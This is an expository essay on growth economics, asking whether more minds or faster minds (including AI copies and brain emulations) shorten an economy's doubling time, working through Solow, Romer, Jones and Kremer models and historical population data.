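# More minds or faster minds: how each changes economic growth

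## What does it mean to add minds, and what does it mean to speed them up?

Economic growth is an increase in the goods and services that an economy produces. Part of it comes from labour, which can increase because more people work or because each person does more work in a year. Populations have often grown, but human brains have always run at about the same pace. Software that could do the work of a human mind would remove that limit. Its owners could copy it, which adds minds, or run it on faster hardware, which speeds minds up.

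In December 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on artificial intelligence at the Singularity Institute, disagreed on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about whether adding minds and speeding them up have the same effect on growth. Hanson had modelled an economy in which computers do the work of people, and guessed that its output would double every week to month. In his 8 December post "True Sources of Disagreement", Yudkowsky complained that the minds in Hanson's account were much like human ones, only cheaper and more numerous, and not even faster. He doubted that in standard economics doubling the population halves the time an economy takes to double, and concluded that "it matters whether you're making more minds or faster ones".

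Hanson had given his view four days earlier, in the comments under Yudkowsky's post "Underconstrained Abstractions". He wrote that economists have many detailed models of teams and labour markets, but the simplest growth models use a single quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers with their hours, speed of thought and training. Anyone who models speed as the only variable is assuming that the rest stay constant. Yudkowsky replied that having a hundred times as many people does not scale like having a hundred times as many years of work. Hanson then allowed that a model could reasonably give research labour its own function of worker speed.

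Hanson was right that a single quantity of labour can include speed, but that quantity is enough only when the total is all that matters. If a hundred people working for a year get a different amount of research done than one person working for a hundred years, then the total leaves out something that affects growth.

### Output, labour and growth rates

Economists write output, meaning everything an economy produces in a year at constant prices, as Y. A production function is the rule that links output to the inputs used. In the version that Robert Solow set out in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), it is

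Y = F(K, L),

where K is capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) and L is labour. Solow assumes constant returns to scale: twice the capital together with twice the labour gives twice the output. He also treats labour as a rate of input, so much of it per year. Robert Lucas, in *On the Mechanics of Economic Development* (1988), measures it in persons "or, equivalently, manhours". For humans the equivalence is nearly true, because hours and working pace differ so little from one person to the next. It is also the step at which speed drops out of sight.

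To bring speed back, let headcount N be the number of minds at work, and let speed s be the amount of thinking a mind does per calendar year, with an ordinary human at 1. If a worker at speed 1 puts in 2,000 hours a year, the economy's labour in worker-hours per calendar year is

L = 2,000 × N × s.

Working longer hours can do a little of what speed does. In his reply to the 8 December post, Hanson treated hours per week as a form of speed, which a company like Intel trades off against salary and experience when it hires for its research labs. An engineer who goes from 40 hours a week to 60 gets 50% more done each week. But a week has only 168 hours, so overtime can't take anyone much beyond four times a 40-hour week, while software has no such limit near human speed.

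The growth rate g is the proportion by which output rises in a year, and the doubling time is how long output takes to double at that rate:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

When growth is slow, the doubling time is close to 70 divided by the percentage growth rate. Lucas cites figures for the United States between 1909 and 1957, when output grew by 2.9 percent a year and hours worked by 1.3 percent. At those rates, output would double in about 24 years and hours worked in about 54.

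A doubling time can also be converted into a growth rate. An economy that doubles every month, at the slow end of Hanson's guess, doubles twelve times in a year and ends it 4,096 times as large, an annual growth rate of 409,500 percent. The shortcut of dividing 70 by the growth rate fails here, since it gives a doubling time of an hour and a half. For growth this fast, the doubling time is the more useful figure.

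Halving the doubling time roughly doubles the growth rate, at least when growth is slow. An economy that doubled every 12 years instead of every 24 would grow at nearly 6 percent a year instead of 2.9. So Yudkowsky was doubting a strong claim, that an economy with twice as many people would grow twice as fast and keep doing so.

To test it, we need Lucas's distinction between growth effects and level effects. A growth effect changes the growth rate along an economy's long-run path. A level effect raises or lowers the whole path without changing its growth rate. If output follows Y = Y₀e^(gt), with g now the continuously compounded rate, a level effect changes Y₀ and a growth effect changes g. If an economy growing at 2.9 percent a year receives a one-off gain of 5 percent, it moves about twenty months ahead of where it would have been and stays that far ahead permanently, but its output still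 doubles every 24 years.

The two are easy to confuse over a short stretch of data. In Lucas's example, a country removes an inefficiency that had reduced its output by 5 percent, and the benefit is spread over ten years. Growth is about half a percentage point higher for that decade, then returns to its earlier rate.

### Two hundred workers, or a hundred at double speed

Suppose one firm employs 200 workers at speed 1 and another employs 100 workers at speed 2. Both have the same equipment, and an hour of work yields $50 of output at either firm.

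| | 200 workers at speed 1 | 100 workers at speed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour per calendar year | 400,000 hours | 400,000 hours |
| Output per calendar year | $20 million | $20 million |
| Output per head, per calendar year | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Output per head, per subjective year | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| People to feed | 200 | 100 |
| Time for a 10,000-hour chain of dependent steps | 5 years | 2.5 years |

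The two firms look the same in a model with a single quantity of labour, because L is 400,000 hours in both. Calendar time is time by the ordinary clock, while subjective time counts the thinking done, so a mind at speed 2 lives two subjective years in each calendar year. Each fast worker therefore produces twice as much as a slow one per calendar year, but the same amount per subjective year.

The cost of running a mind depends on what it runs on. If the fast workers had ordinary human bodies, a hundred of them would eat half as much as two hundred ordinary workers, leaving their firm more to invest. But if the cost of running a mind rises in proportion to its speed, as a computer's electricity bill roughly does, most of that saving disappears.

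The last row concerns serial work, which must be done one step at a time because each step needs the result of the one before. Suppose there are ten steps and each takes one person 1,000 hours. At speed 1 the work takes five years, and the other 199 workers cannot shorten it. Doubling the speed to 2 cuts the time to two and a half years.

The firm with more workers can start 200 such chains at once and finish all of them after five years. The firm with fast workers finishes 100 after two and a half years and another 100 by the end of the fifth, so the two firms complete the same number of projects. But the firm with fast workers gets half of its results early, and its second hundred projects can build on the first hundred. That may be worth a great deal if the projects are research, but if they are unrelated, the firm gains little beyond the earlier delivery.

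### Digital minds

Neither quantity is easy to change among humans. A new worker takes about two decades to raise and train, and s stays close to 1. With digital minds, meaning software that can do the mental work of a person, somebody can choose and pay for both N and s.

One version is the brain emulation, or "em", a computer that closely mimics the signals in a particular human brain. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes what a world full of ems might look like. Copying an em onto blank hardware produces a second one with the same memories and habits, so an employer could train one worker and then copy it a million times. Ems could also run at different speeds. A "kilo-em" thinks 1,000 times as fast as a human, and a "milli-em" thinks at a thousandth of human speed.

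Hanson expects the hardware cost of an em to be roughly proportional to its speed. His reason, given in his blog post *Fast Em Bosses*, is that the brain does a huge number of things in parallel with cells far slower than electronic circuits, which leaves a lot of room to run the same design faster. He puts the end of that range at perhaps a million times human speed, beyond which each extra 1 percent of speed costs more than 1 percent. Nobody has built an em, so this is an estimate from what is known of brains and chips. There is a limit at the slow end too. As AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains, a mind running at half speed needs half the computing power but about as much memory as before. Put as a formula, the cost of a population of ems is roughly

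cost = N × (a × s + m),

where a is the cost of computing for one mind at human speed and m is the cost of storing it. While computing dominates, a thousand ems at speed 1 cost about as much as one em at speed 1,000.

AI already involves a similar choice between running more copies of a model and running each copy faster. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming* that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a second with a model like the Chinese Kimi K2.6. The range is wide because the amount of text in each request varies. At 100 tokens a second per copy, the chips could run 5 million to 200 million copies. At 50 tokens a second, they could in theory run twice as many.

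Forecasts about AI tend to raise the number of minds and their speed together. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, defines "powerful AI" partly as millions of instances, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In a single labour aggregate, a million instances at 10 times human speed would count as ten million people. Amodei adds that the response time of the physical world may hold them back. This limit applies to speed in particular, because an experiment that takes a calendar month takes a month however fast the experimenter thinks.

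With minds this fast, a growth rate means little unless we know whose time it is measured in. A kilo-em experiences 83 subjective years in one calendar month. If the economy doubled every month, far faster than any growth humans have seen, it would double only once in 83 years of the kilo-em's life. Measured in the kilo-em's time, the economy would be growing more slowly than the American economy did in the first half of the twentieth century.

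### One-off increases, steady growth and feedback

"More minds" and "faster minds" can each mean at least three things. The simplest is a one-off rise, in which N goes from 100 to 200, or s goes from 1 to 2, and stays there.

Solow models steady growth by assuming that the labour force grows at a constant rate n, set outside the model, so that L = L₀e^(nt). Human speed has never grown this way, but computing capacity does. According to a November 2026 data insight in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, which would mean doubling every five and a half months if it continued. This capacity is closer to N × s than to either factor alone, so the figure doesn't show how much of it goes into more agents and how much into faster ones.

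The remaining case is feedback, where N or s rises because output has risen. Population grew this way for most of history. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* describes how, over the last 10,000 years, rising output led to more labour as well as more capital and better technology, and growth accelerated. The demographic transition, the shift to smaller families as countries grew richer, came in the late nineteenth century. After that, higher output no longer led to more people, and growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating.

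Digital minds could restore the link, since an economy can spend its output on hardware to run them. For example, suppose that digital labour equal to one human produces $100,000 a year, that the hardware for it costs $20,000, and that the economy spends 20 percent of its output on such hardware. If we ignore wear and tear and every other input, each unit of labour pays for one new unit a year, and the economy doubles in a little over eight months.

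Starting with twice as many minds makes this economy twice as large but leaves its doubling time at eight months. Halving the price of hardware cuts the doubling time to four months. Because the loop depends only on total labour, it makes no difference whether the new hardware runs more minds or faster ones.

So one can agree with Yudkowsky about population and still expect Hanson's explosive growth. Hanson holds that the speed of ems "should not much increase growth". He expects the em economy to grow fast mainly because factories could make labour as quickly as they make other capital. Yudkowsky also had a feedback loop in mind, but in his, researchers get faster because they run on computer chips that their own civilisation keeps improving.

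## Does doubling the population halve the doubling time in standard growth models?

Doubling the population halves the doubling time in one of the three main families of growth model, but generally not in the other two. More people produce more goods in all three, but the families differ in how population affects technology, the methods and designs that determine how much a worker with given equipment can produce.

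Yudkowsky's remark was about a one-off doubling, after which the population keeps growing at its old rate. A conclusion that holds only when the population grows faster year after year is easy to misapply to this case.

### Solow and Swan: technology from outside the model

The Australian economist Trevor Swan published a growth model much like Solow's in the same year, 1956. *Trevor Swan and the Neoclassical Growth Model* (Dimand and Spencer, 2009) quotes an anniversary address in which Solow said that Swan's article has the essentials of the theory and asked why his own version had become the standard.

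The model starts from a community that invests a fixed share i of its output, so that its capital grows by iY a year. (Solow counts output after the replacement of worn-out equipment, which is why no term for wear appears.) Let k be capital per worker and f(k) the output of a worker who has that much capital. If the labour force grows at rate n, then

dk/dt = i × f(k) − n × k.

The first term is new capital per worker, and the second is the capital needed to give new workers as much as existing workers have. When workers have few machines, an extra machine adds a lot of output, so the first term is larger and k rises. Each further machine adds less output, and k stops rising when the two terms are equal. If an economy starts with more capital per worker than this, k falls to the same level. Without technical progress, capital, labour and output then all grow at the population growth rate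 n, whatever the initial size of the population.

Solow then lets technology improve. In his simplest case, which uses the Cobb-Douglas production function,

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α),

where A is the level of technology and α, often about a third, measures how strongly output responds to capital. A grows at a constant rate x, and nothing in the economy affects that rate. The growth rate of output is then x, plus α times the growth of capital, plus (1−α) times the growth of labour. Because investment is a fixed share of output, capital and output must in the long run grow at the same rate g, so

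g = x + αg + (1−α)n, which gives g = n + x/(1−α).

Solow's paper gives a slightly lower figure for output growth, n + αx/(1−α). This is a mistake, because it includes the gain from the capital that better technology makes possible but omits the direct gain from the technology.

The formula contains the growth rates of population and technology, but not the size of the population. If α is one third and n and x are both 1 percent, output grows at 2.5 percent a year and doubles every 28 years.

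If this population doubles overnight, twice as many workers share the same machines. Output jumps by 59 percent, and output per worker falls by 21 percent. Investment also jumps by 59 percent, so growth in the capital stock rises from 2.5 to 4 percent a year, which raises output growth from 2.5 to 3.0 percent. The extra growth fades as capital catches up with the workforce, but the ratio of capital to output takes about 42 years to recover half of its fall. In the end, output is twice what it would have been, output per worker is back on its old path, and the economy again doubles every 28 years. To halve the doubling time, growth would have to rise to about 5 percent and stay there.

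Faster population growth does raise output growth permanently. If n rises from 1 to 2 percent, output growth rises from 2.5 to 3.5 percent and the doubling time falls from 28 years to 20. Output per worker still grows at 1.5 percent a year, but its level ends up about 15 percent lower than it would otherwise be, because more investment goes into equipping new workers.

Solow himself noted that assuming constant returns to scale leaves out scarce land. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) puts natural resources' share of output below 5 percent. If the share were 5 percent, in a Cobb-Douglas economy with the same α, doubling the population would eventually raise output by about 90 percent and lower output per person by about 5 percent. Scarce land therefore makes the effect on the level of output smaller, but the doubling still does not change the long-run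 growth rate.

The other is an economy that can produce with capital alone. Solow gives the example Y = (c√K + √L)², where c measures how productive capital is. If c and the investment share, i, are high enough, capital per worker rises forever and the growth rate settles at i × c². A larger population would not raise long-run growth, and faster population growth would raise it only if the population grew faster than i × c².

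### Romer, Aghion and Howitt: technology in proportion to research

Solow's model takes x as given. In *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer 1990), x results from work that people do for profit. Firms pay for research because they can patent a new design and charge for the product, but others can still read the patent and learn from it.

The argument depends on ideas being nonrival, which means that any number of people can use the same idea at the same time. In Romer's example, a firm uses 10,000 hours of engineering to design a 20-megabyte disk drive. To make twice as much storage, the firm needs a second factory and a second set of workers, but both factories can use the same design. If the firm had also put twice as many hours into the design and got a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would make three times as much storage as the original one. So an economy that doubles its people,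 machines and research effort can more than double its output.

Technology in Romer's model improves according to

dA/dt = δ × H × A,

where δ is a constant and H is the human capital at work in research, meaning researchers weighted by their education and training. Economists call an equation of this kind an idea production function. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, which is δ × H. Twice as many equally skilled researchers therefore produce twice the growth rate, and since nothing in the equation wears the effect away, it is permanent. Romer holds the population constant, and in that case output grows at the same rate as technology. An economy with twice the researchers doubles its output in half the time.

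So Yudkowsky's remark is wrong about this model. The model was not obscure. It was eighteen years old when he wrote, and Romer later won a Nobel Prize for it.

In Romer's model, though, human capital has to double, not just the number of people. A larger supply of unskilled labour raises output but doesn't change the growth rate, so he thought that a huge home population was no substitute for trade in countries such as China and India. Trade could connect them to other countries' human capital. He calculated that two identical economies would both have grown faster if they had always been a single economy.

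They would in fact have grown more than twice as fast, because the share of skilled people in research rises as well. Romer's solution for the growth rate, with H now standing for all the human capital in the economy, is

g = (δH − Λρ) / (1 + Λη),

where ρ measures how impatient people are, η how much they dislike uneven consumption, and Λ depends on the production function. For example, let Λ and η be 1, ρ be 2 percent and δH be 6 percent. Growth is 2 percent a year, and a third of human capital works in research. Doubling H raises the share in research to 42 percent and growth to 5 percent. The doubling time falls from 35 years to 14, which is more than the halving that Yudkowsky doubted.

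Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt reached a similar result in *A Model of Growth through Creative Destruction* (1992). Romer's researchers add new products to the old ones, whereas in Aghion and Howitt's model each innovation replaces an older product with a better one. Each innovation raises productivity by the same percentage, and the number of innovations in a year depends on the amount of research. Suppose each innovation adds 5 percent to productivity and researchers produce one every two and a half years on average. Productivity then grows at about 2 percent a year. If twice as many researchers produce an innovation every fifteen months, it grows at about 4 percent.

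In *Growth*, Jones (1998) groups these models together because their growth rate is proportional to the total amount of research. Economists call any effect of an economy's size on its income or growth a scale effect, and in these models the effect is on growth.

The same feature makes steady population growth a problem. If the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year, so does the rate at which technology improves. A rate of 2 percent a year now would become 4 percent in 70 years and 8 percent in 140. Technology would improve about 400-fold over those 140 years, compared with 16-fold at a steady 2 percent. If the population grew by 2 percent a year, the rate would reach 8 percent within 70 years. In the twentieth century, research workforces grew many times over, but growth did not speed up.

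### Jones: ideas that get harder to find

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, drew the consequence in Jones (1995), *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. He kept Romer's account of where ideas come from but loosened the link between research and growth. His idea production function is

dA/dt = θ × N^λ × A^φ.

N is the number of researchers, assumed for now to be a fixed share of all minds at work, so it grows at the same rate n as the population. θ is a constant. The parallel exponent λ allows for the possibility that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output of ideas, for instance because two teams make the same discovery.

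The knowledge exponent φ measures how existing technology affects the search for more. Earlier discoveries can help, as computers help design new drugs. They can also make new discoveries harder, if researchers found the easy ideas first. Suppose that technology, A, has doubled. When φ is 1, each researcher adds twice as much to A in a year as before, which is the same percentage increase. When φ is 0, each researcher adds the same absolute amount, which is half as much in percentage terms. When φ is −2, each adds a quarter of the old amount, or an eighth as much in percentage terms.

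Romer's equation is the case where φ is exactly 1. He wrote that unbounded growth in his model was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He made this assumption because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were running out, and because it kept the algebra simple.

To find the long-run growth rate when φ is below 1, divide Jones's equation by A:

growth rate of A = θ × N^λ / A^(1−φ).

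More researchers raise the top of this fraction, and better technology raises the bottom. For the growth rate to stay constant, the two have to rise equally fast. The top grows at λ times n, and the bottom at (1−φ) times the growth rate of A. Setting them equal gives

long-run growth rate of A = λn / (1−φ).

The size of the population has dropped out because its effect on growth is temporary. When N doubles, the top of the fraction rises at once and technology improves faster. But then A climbs above the path it would have followed, which raises the bottom, so each percent of progress takes more research. Growth slows until the top and the bottom are again rising equally fast. If φ were 1, the bottom would always equal 1, and growth would not slow.

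Doubling the population permanently raises the level of technology to 2^(λ/(1−φ)) times what it would otherwise have been. Only a lasting rise in the population growth rate, n, changes the long-run growth rate. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth because people inside the model produce the ideas, but long-run growth depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

In Jones's model, a large population is still an advantage because ideas are nonrival, so more researchers mean more ideas for everybody. But the scale effect is now on the level of income per person instead of its growth rate.

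### A worked example

Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, finds that American data are roughly consistent with φ = −2 if λ is 1. With these values, if the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year, the formula gives long-run technological growth of 1/3 percent a year, so technology doubles in about 208 years.

Now double the researchers overnight and let their number go on growing at 1 percent. Technological growth jumps to 0.67 percent, exactly twice its old rate. For an instant, the claim that Yudkowsky doubted is true of technology. To see how long it stays true, note that with φ = −2 the cube of A rises each year by an amount proportional to the number of researchers. Adding up those amounts gives, t years after the doubling,

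A / (A without the doubling) = (2 − e^(−0.01t))^(1/3).

| Years after the researchers double | Technological growth per year | Technology compared with no doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67% | the same |
| 20 | 0.56% | 6% higher |
| 40 | 0.50% | 10% higher |
| 100 | 0.41% | 18% higher |
| 200 | 0.36% | 23% higher |
| In the long run | 0.33% | 26% higher |

About half of the extra growth is gone after 40 years. The gain in technology is still increasing then and is permanent, but it is modest for a doubling of the research workforce.

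The effect on the economy's doubling time is smaller still. In the simplest version of Jones's model, total output is proportional to technology times the number of workers, so it grows at 1.33 percent a year and doubles every 52 years. If the whole population doubles, output doubles immediately and then grows at 1.67 percent, a rate that would double it again in 42 years if it lasted. The doubling time then gradually returns to 52 years. Output ends up about two and a half times as large as it would have been, and output per person ends up 26 percent higher, compared with no gain in Solow's model.

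Unlike a one-time doubling, faster population growth has no immediate effect on technological growth but raises it permanently. If the number of researchers starts to grow at 2 percent a year instead of doubling overnight, technological growth is still 0.33 percent on the first day and takes about 55 years to get halfway to its new long-run rate of 0.67 percent. Technology in this economy takes about 110 years to overtake technology in the economy whose population doubled once, and its lead then keeps growing.

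Trammell and Korinek use the same model and, as in this example, take λ/(1−φ) to be about one third. That ratio determines the eventual gain of 26 percent, but the path to it depends on the individual values of λ and 1−φ, and we can't tell from the estimates whether both are high or both are low.

An annual growth rate of 0.33 percent is far below the roughly 2 percent a year at which American income per person has grown for 150 years. Jones attributes only around 20 percent of growth since 1950 to population, and the rest to more schooling, a better match between people and jobs, and a rising share of people in research around the world. None of these improvements can continue forever. They are level effects that happen to have arrived one after another for decades, and Jones infers that growth could slow markedly once they are exhausted.

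An economy can therefore double N without any births by doubling the share of its people who do research, and the arithmetic of the example stays the same. Better training has the same kind of effect. If each year of education makes a researcher 5 percent more productive, someone with 20 years of education is about 2.7 times as productive as someone with none, and the gain stops there. Researcher quality could keep growing, as a population can, only if a child whose parents had twice the human capital learned twice as much in an hour. Jones finds essentially no evidence that people learn this way.

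It also matters whose population doubles. Ideas cross borders, so a small country like Luxembourg grows partly because of discoveries made elsewhere, and doubling its population would do almost nothing to the technology it uses. The N in the equation is better read as the number of researchers in all the countries that share ideas.

### When the number of researchers stops growing

Jones's formula gives zero long-run growth when n is zero. Technology still improves, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. In the example, if technology is growing at 0.33 percent a year when the research workforce stops expanding, the next doubling of technology takes 700 years and the one after it takes 5,600.

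Doubling the number of researchers would halve each doubling time, to 350 years and 2,800 years. When N is constant and λ is 1, progress depends only on the number of researcher-years that have gone into it, and twice as many researchers supply those in half the time. Yet the two economies' growth rates hardly differ on any distant date, because the larger economy completes each doubling sooner and then faces harder problems. After 700 years, the larger economy grows at 0.044 percent a year and the smaller at 0.042 percent.

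If the workforce kept shrinking, technology would eventually stop improving. Jones notes on his page *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones* that women in rich countries now have fewer than two children on average, and he thinks it a distinct possibility that world population will decline instead of levelling off. If the number of researchers in the example fell by 1 percent each year, technology would only ever rise by another 26 percent in total.

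### How close φ is to 1

Romer's growth effect (φ = 1) and Jones's level effect (φ < 1) are distinct in the algebra but can be hard to tell apart over any period that people care about. If λ = 1, φ = 0.9 and the population grows by 0.1 percent a year, long-run technological growth is 1 percent a year. Doubling the number of researchers raises growth to 2 percent at first, and 400 years later it is still about 1.5 percent. Technology eventually ends up about a thousand times higher than it would have been without the doubling. This is formally a level effect, but for the first few centuries it would look much like Romer's growth effect.

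If φ is above 1, growth speeds up even with a constant number of researchers, and technology in the equation becomes infinite at a finite date. With φ = 1.5 and technology growing at 2 percent today, that date is 100 years away, and doubling the number of researchers would cut the wait to 50 years. Jones rules this case out by assumption.

After Jones's criticism, other economists tried to keep Romer's φ of 1 while avoiding growth that accelerates with population. Alwyn Young's *Growth Without Scale Effects* (1998) is one such attempt. In models of this type, a larger population makes a wider range of products, and researchers are spread across all of them. If twice as many people make twice as many products, each product has as many researchers as before and improves at the same pace. Doubling the population then raises income per person through greater variety, but not its long-run growth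 rate. Unlike in Jones's model, a constant population can sustain steady growth, and moving a larger share of people into research permanently raises the growth rate.

Jones showed how much Young's result depends on the number of products rising exactly in proportion to population. If it rises only with the square root of population, twice the people make 41 percent more products. Each product then has 41 percent more researchers, its growth rate rises by 41 percent, and Romer's scale effect returns in a weaker form. If the number of products rises faster than population, research per product falls until only population growth sustains income growth, as in Jones's own model. Young's result therefore requires two coincidences, that φ equals 1 and that the number of products rises exactly in proportion to population, while Romer's requires only the first. Jones's holds for any φ below 1, which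 is a good reason to prefer it unless there is evidence against it.

For the three main families, the effects of the two changes are:

| Model | The population doubles once | The population grows faster |
|---|---|---|
| Solow and Swan | Output eventually doubles. Long-run growth and the doubling time do not change. | Output grows faster for good, by as many percentage points as the population. Output per person grows no faster. |
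| Romer; Aghion and Howitt | The growth rate of technology at least doubles, provided skills double too. If the population is otherwise constant, the doubling time of output falls by half or more. | Growth accelerates without limit, and does so sooner. |
| Jones | Technological growth rises at first, then returns to its old rate. Technology ends up higher by a factor of 2^(λ/(1−φ)), or 26% in the example. | Technology and output per person grow faster for good. Long-run technological growth rises in proportion to n. |

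## Did larger populations make economies grow faster in the past?

History can help us choose between these models because the number of people alive has varied widely. For thousands of years, population and its growth rate seem to have risen together, although the ancient population figures are poor. In the twentieth century, the number of researchers rose steeply without a similar rise in the rate of economic growth.

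### More people, more ideas, more people

The best-known case for a link is in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993). The economist Michael Kremer assumes that each person has some chance of inventing something, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. Everybody can use an invention, so technology improves at a rate proportional to population:

growth rate of A = θ × N.

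This is Jones's equation with λ and φ both equal to 1. Kremer adds an assumption from Thomas Malthus: whenever people have more than they need to get by, their number grows until income per person falls back to its old level. With a fixed amount of land, output is

Y = A × N^(1−γ),

where γ is land's share of output. Income per person is then A / N^γ. If it always returns to the same level, N^γ has to grow as fast as A, so

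growth rate of N = (growth rate of A) / γ = (θ/γ) × N.

If γ is one third, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually supports about 3 percent more people at the same standard of living.

Under these assumptions, the claim that Yudkowsky doubted is true. A population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate, and output grows at the same rate as population because income per person does not change. Each doubling therefore takes half as long as the one before. If one takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, and the population becomes infinite after 2,000 years. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two fellow engineers fitted a curve of this kind to population data and found, presumably in jest, that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

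Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. In a regression on 37 periods, population grew about 0.52 percentage points a year faster for each extra billion people. The fitted line passed almost exactly through the origin, as the model predicts. The table compares that line with the estimates for a few dates.

| Year | World population | Estimated growth per year, until the next date in the data | Growth implied by Kremer's regression |
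|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 2.3% |

Other periods fit the pattern less well. The world had slightly fewer people in 1400 than in 1200 because of the Mongol conquests and the Black Death. After the 1960s, population kept rising while its growth rate fell.

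The same pattern could arise if technology sped up by itself and population merely followed. Kremer calculates that if the number of people had no effect on invention (λ = 0), φ would have to be about 4 to match the record. Each doubling of technology would then multiply its growth rate by eight. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate rose nowhere near eightfold.

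### Regions cut off by the sea

Population and technology affect each other, so a single time series for the whole world cannot easily show which one led. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, rising seas split humanity into groups that had almost no contact until about 1500. If population density was the same everywhere at that time, the groups with more land started with more people.

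| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

By 1500, the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by size. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farms, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians also hunted and gathered, but they had no boomerangs or spear-throwers and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On tiny Flinders Island nearby, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If size made no difference, the chance of the four surviving populations ranking in this order would be 1 in 24.

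That is suggestive, but it is one ranking of four places. A large landmass has other advantages, such as more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. The densities also fit less well than the ranking. Kremer chose θ/γ to match the Old World, and the model then gives the Americas less than a sixth of the density they had. That value is also more than six times the one from the regression on world population. Kremer suggests that errors in the starting population and some contact between regions could explain part of the gap.

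### Steady acceleration or a few jumps?

In Kremer's model, growth speeds up a little with every extra person. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes the same history as long periods of steady growth separated by jumps to faster growth. The world economy doubled about every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering. Farming became dominant around 4900 BC and cut the doubling time to 909 years. Hanson's model gives a doubling time of 6.3 years for industry, but the economy was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote. He attributes the gap to a slow transition from farming to industry that was still under way.

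In Hanson's account, the world economy doubled seven or eight times in the farming period without a lasting change in its growth rate, so more farmers did not make it grow faster. But he suggests that a jump to a faster way of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. If so, more people could bring the next jump forward.

Hanson's curve has an average error of 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best curve of von Foerster's type. But it has eight adjustable numbers, while von Foerster's has two or three, so it would probably fit better even if history had no jumps.

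A more serious problem is the data. Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Kremer had argued that random errors would work against his result, because an underestimate of population makes the growth that follows look too fast. That is true of random errors, but the argument doesn't apply if someone filled in the figures from a general idea of how populations grow.

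The studies are also not independent of one another. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, took his population figures from Kremer. Hanson used DeLong's (1998) estimates of world output, replacing only the figures from before 10,000 BC. DeLong had derived his ancient estimates from much the same population series as Kremer's.

Garfinkel also used the population estimates up to 1700 to fit a formula in which the growth rate depends on population raised to a power b. In Kremer's simple model b is 1, and under steady exponential growth it is 0. The estimate of b lay between about −0.2 and 0.5. Garfinkel concludes that growth certainly increased around the Industrial Revolution, but that a one-off transition explains this at least as well as a trend that began with the first farms.

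Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied under Garfinkel's post that continuous acceleration was still the better guess, because it needs fewer assumptions and fits the more reliable data from after 1500. He agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use. He calculated that if the economy grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate would have produced 13,000-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years. Kremer's population figures imply only about 40-fold growth over that earlier period, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for AD 1 is too low, and the economy only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth, and the evidence of a speed-up before 1500 mostly disappears.

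David Roodman, who had modelled long-run growth for Open Philanthropy, objected in the same discussion that b does not have to be 1. Growth accelerates at any value above 0, and he estimates b at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC. At that value, an economy twice as large grows 46 percent faster, which shortens its doubling time by about a third, instead of by half as when b is 1. Roodman also thinks jumps are plausible. When he fitted his model to data up to 1700, the estimated chance of output being as high as it was in 1820 was only about one in ten.

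Everyone in this dispute accepts that the world economy grew much faster in 1900, with 1.6 billion people, than in 10,000 BC, with perhaps 4 million. But the evidence is too weak to show that each doubling of the population in between halved the time the economy took to double.

### Twentieth-century research

Records for the twentieth century are far better, and they count against any model in which growth is proportional to the number of researchers. Jones based his 1995 criticism of Romer on this evidence. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured research productivity, the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. They found that US research effort has grown by a factor of 20 since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed, according to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*.

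Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or grows by about 35 percent a year. That rate held steady between 1971 and 2014, but the research effort behind it grew 18-fold. If the growth rate had risen in proportion to research effort, the transistor count would have been doubling every 40 days by 2014. Similarly, American crop yields grew by about 1.5 percent a year from 1969 to 2009, while research effort rose between 6-fold and 24-fold, depending on the crop.

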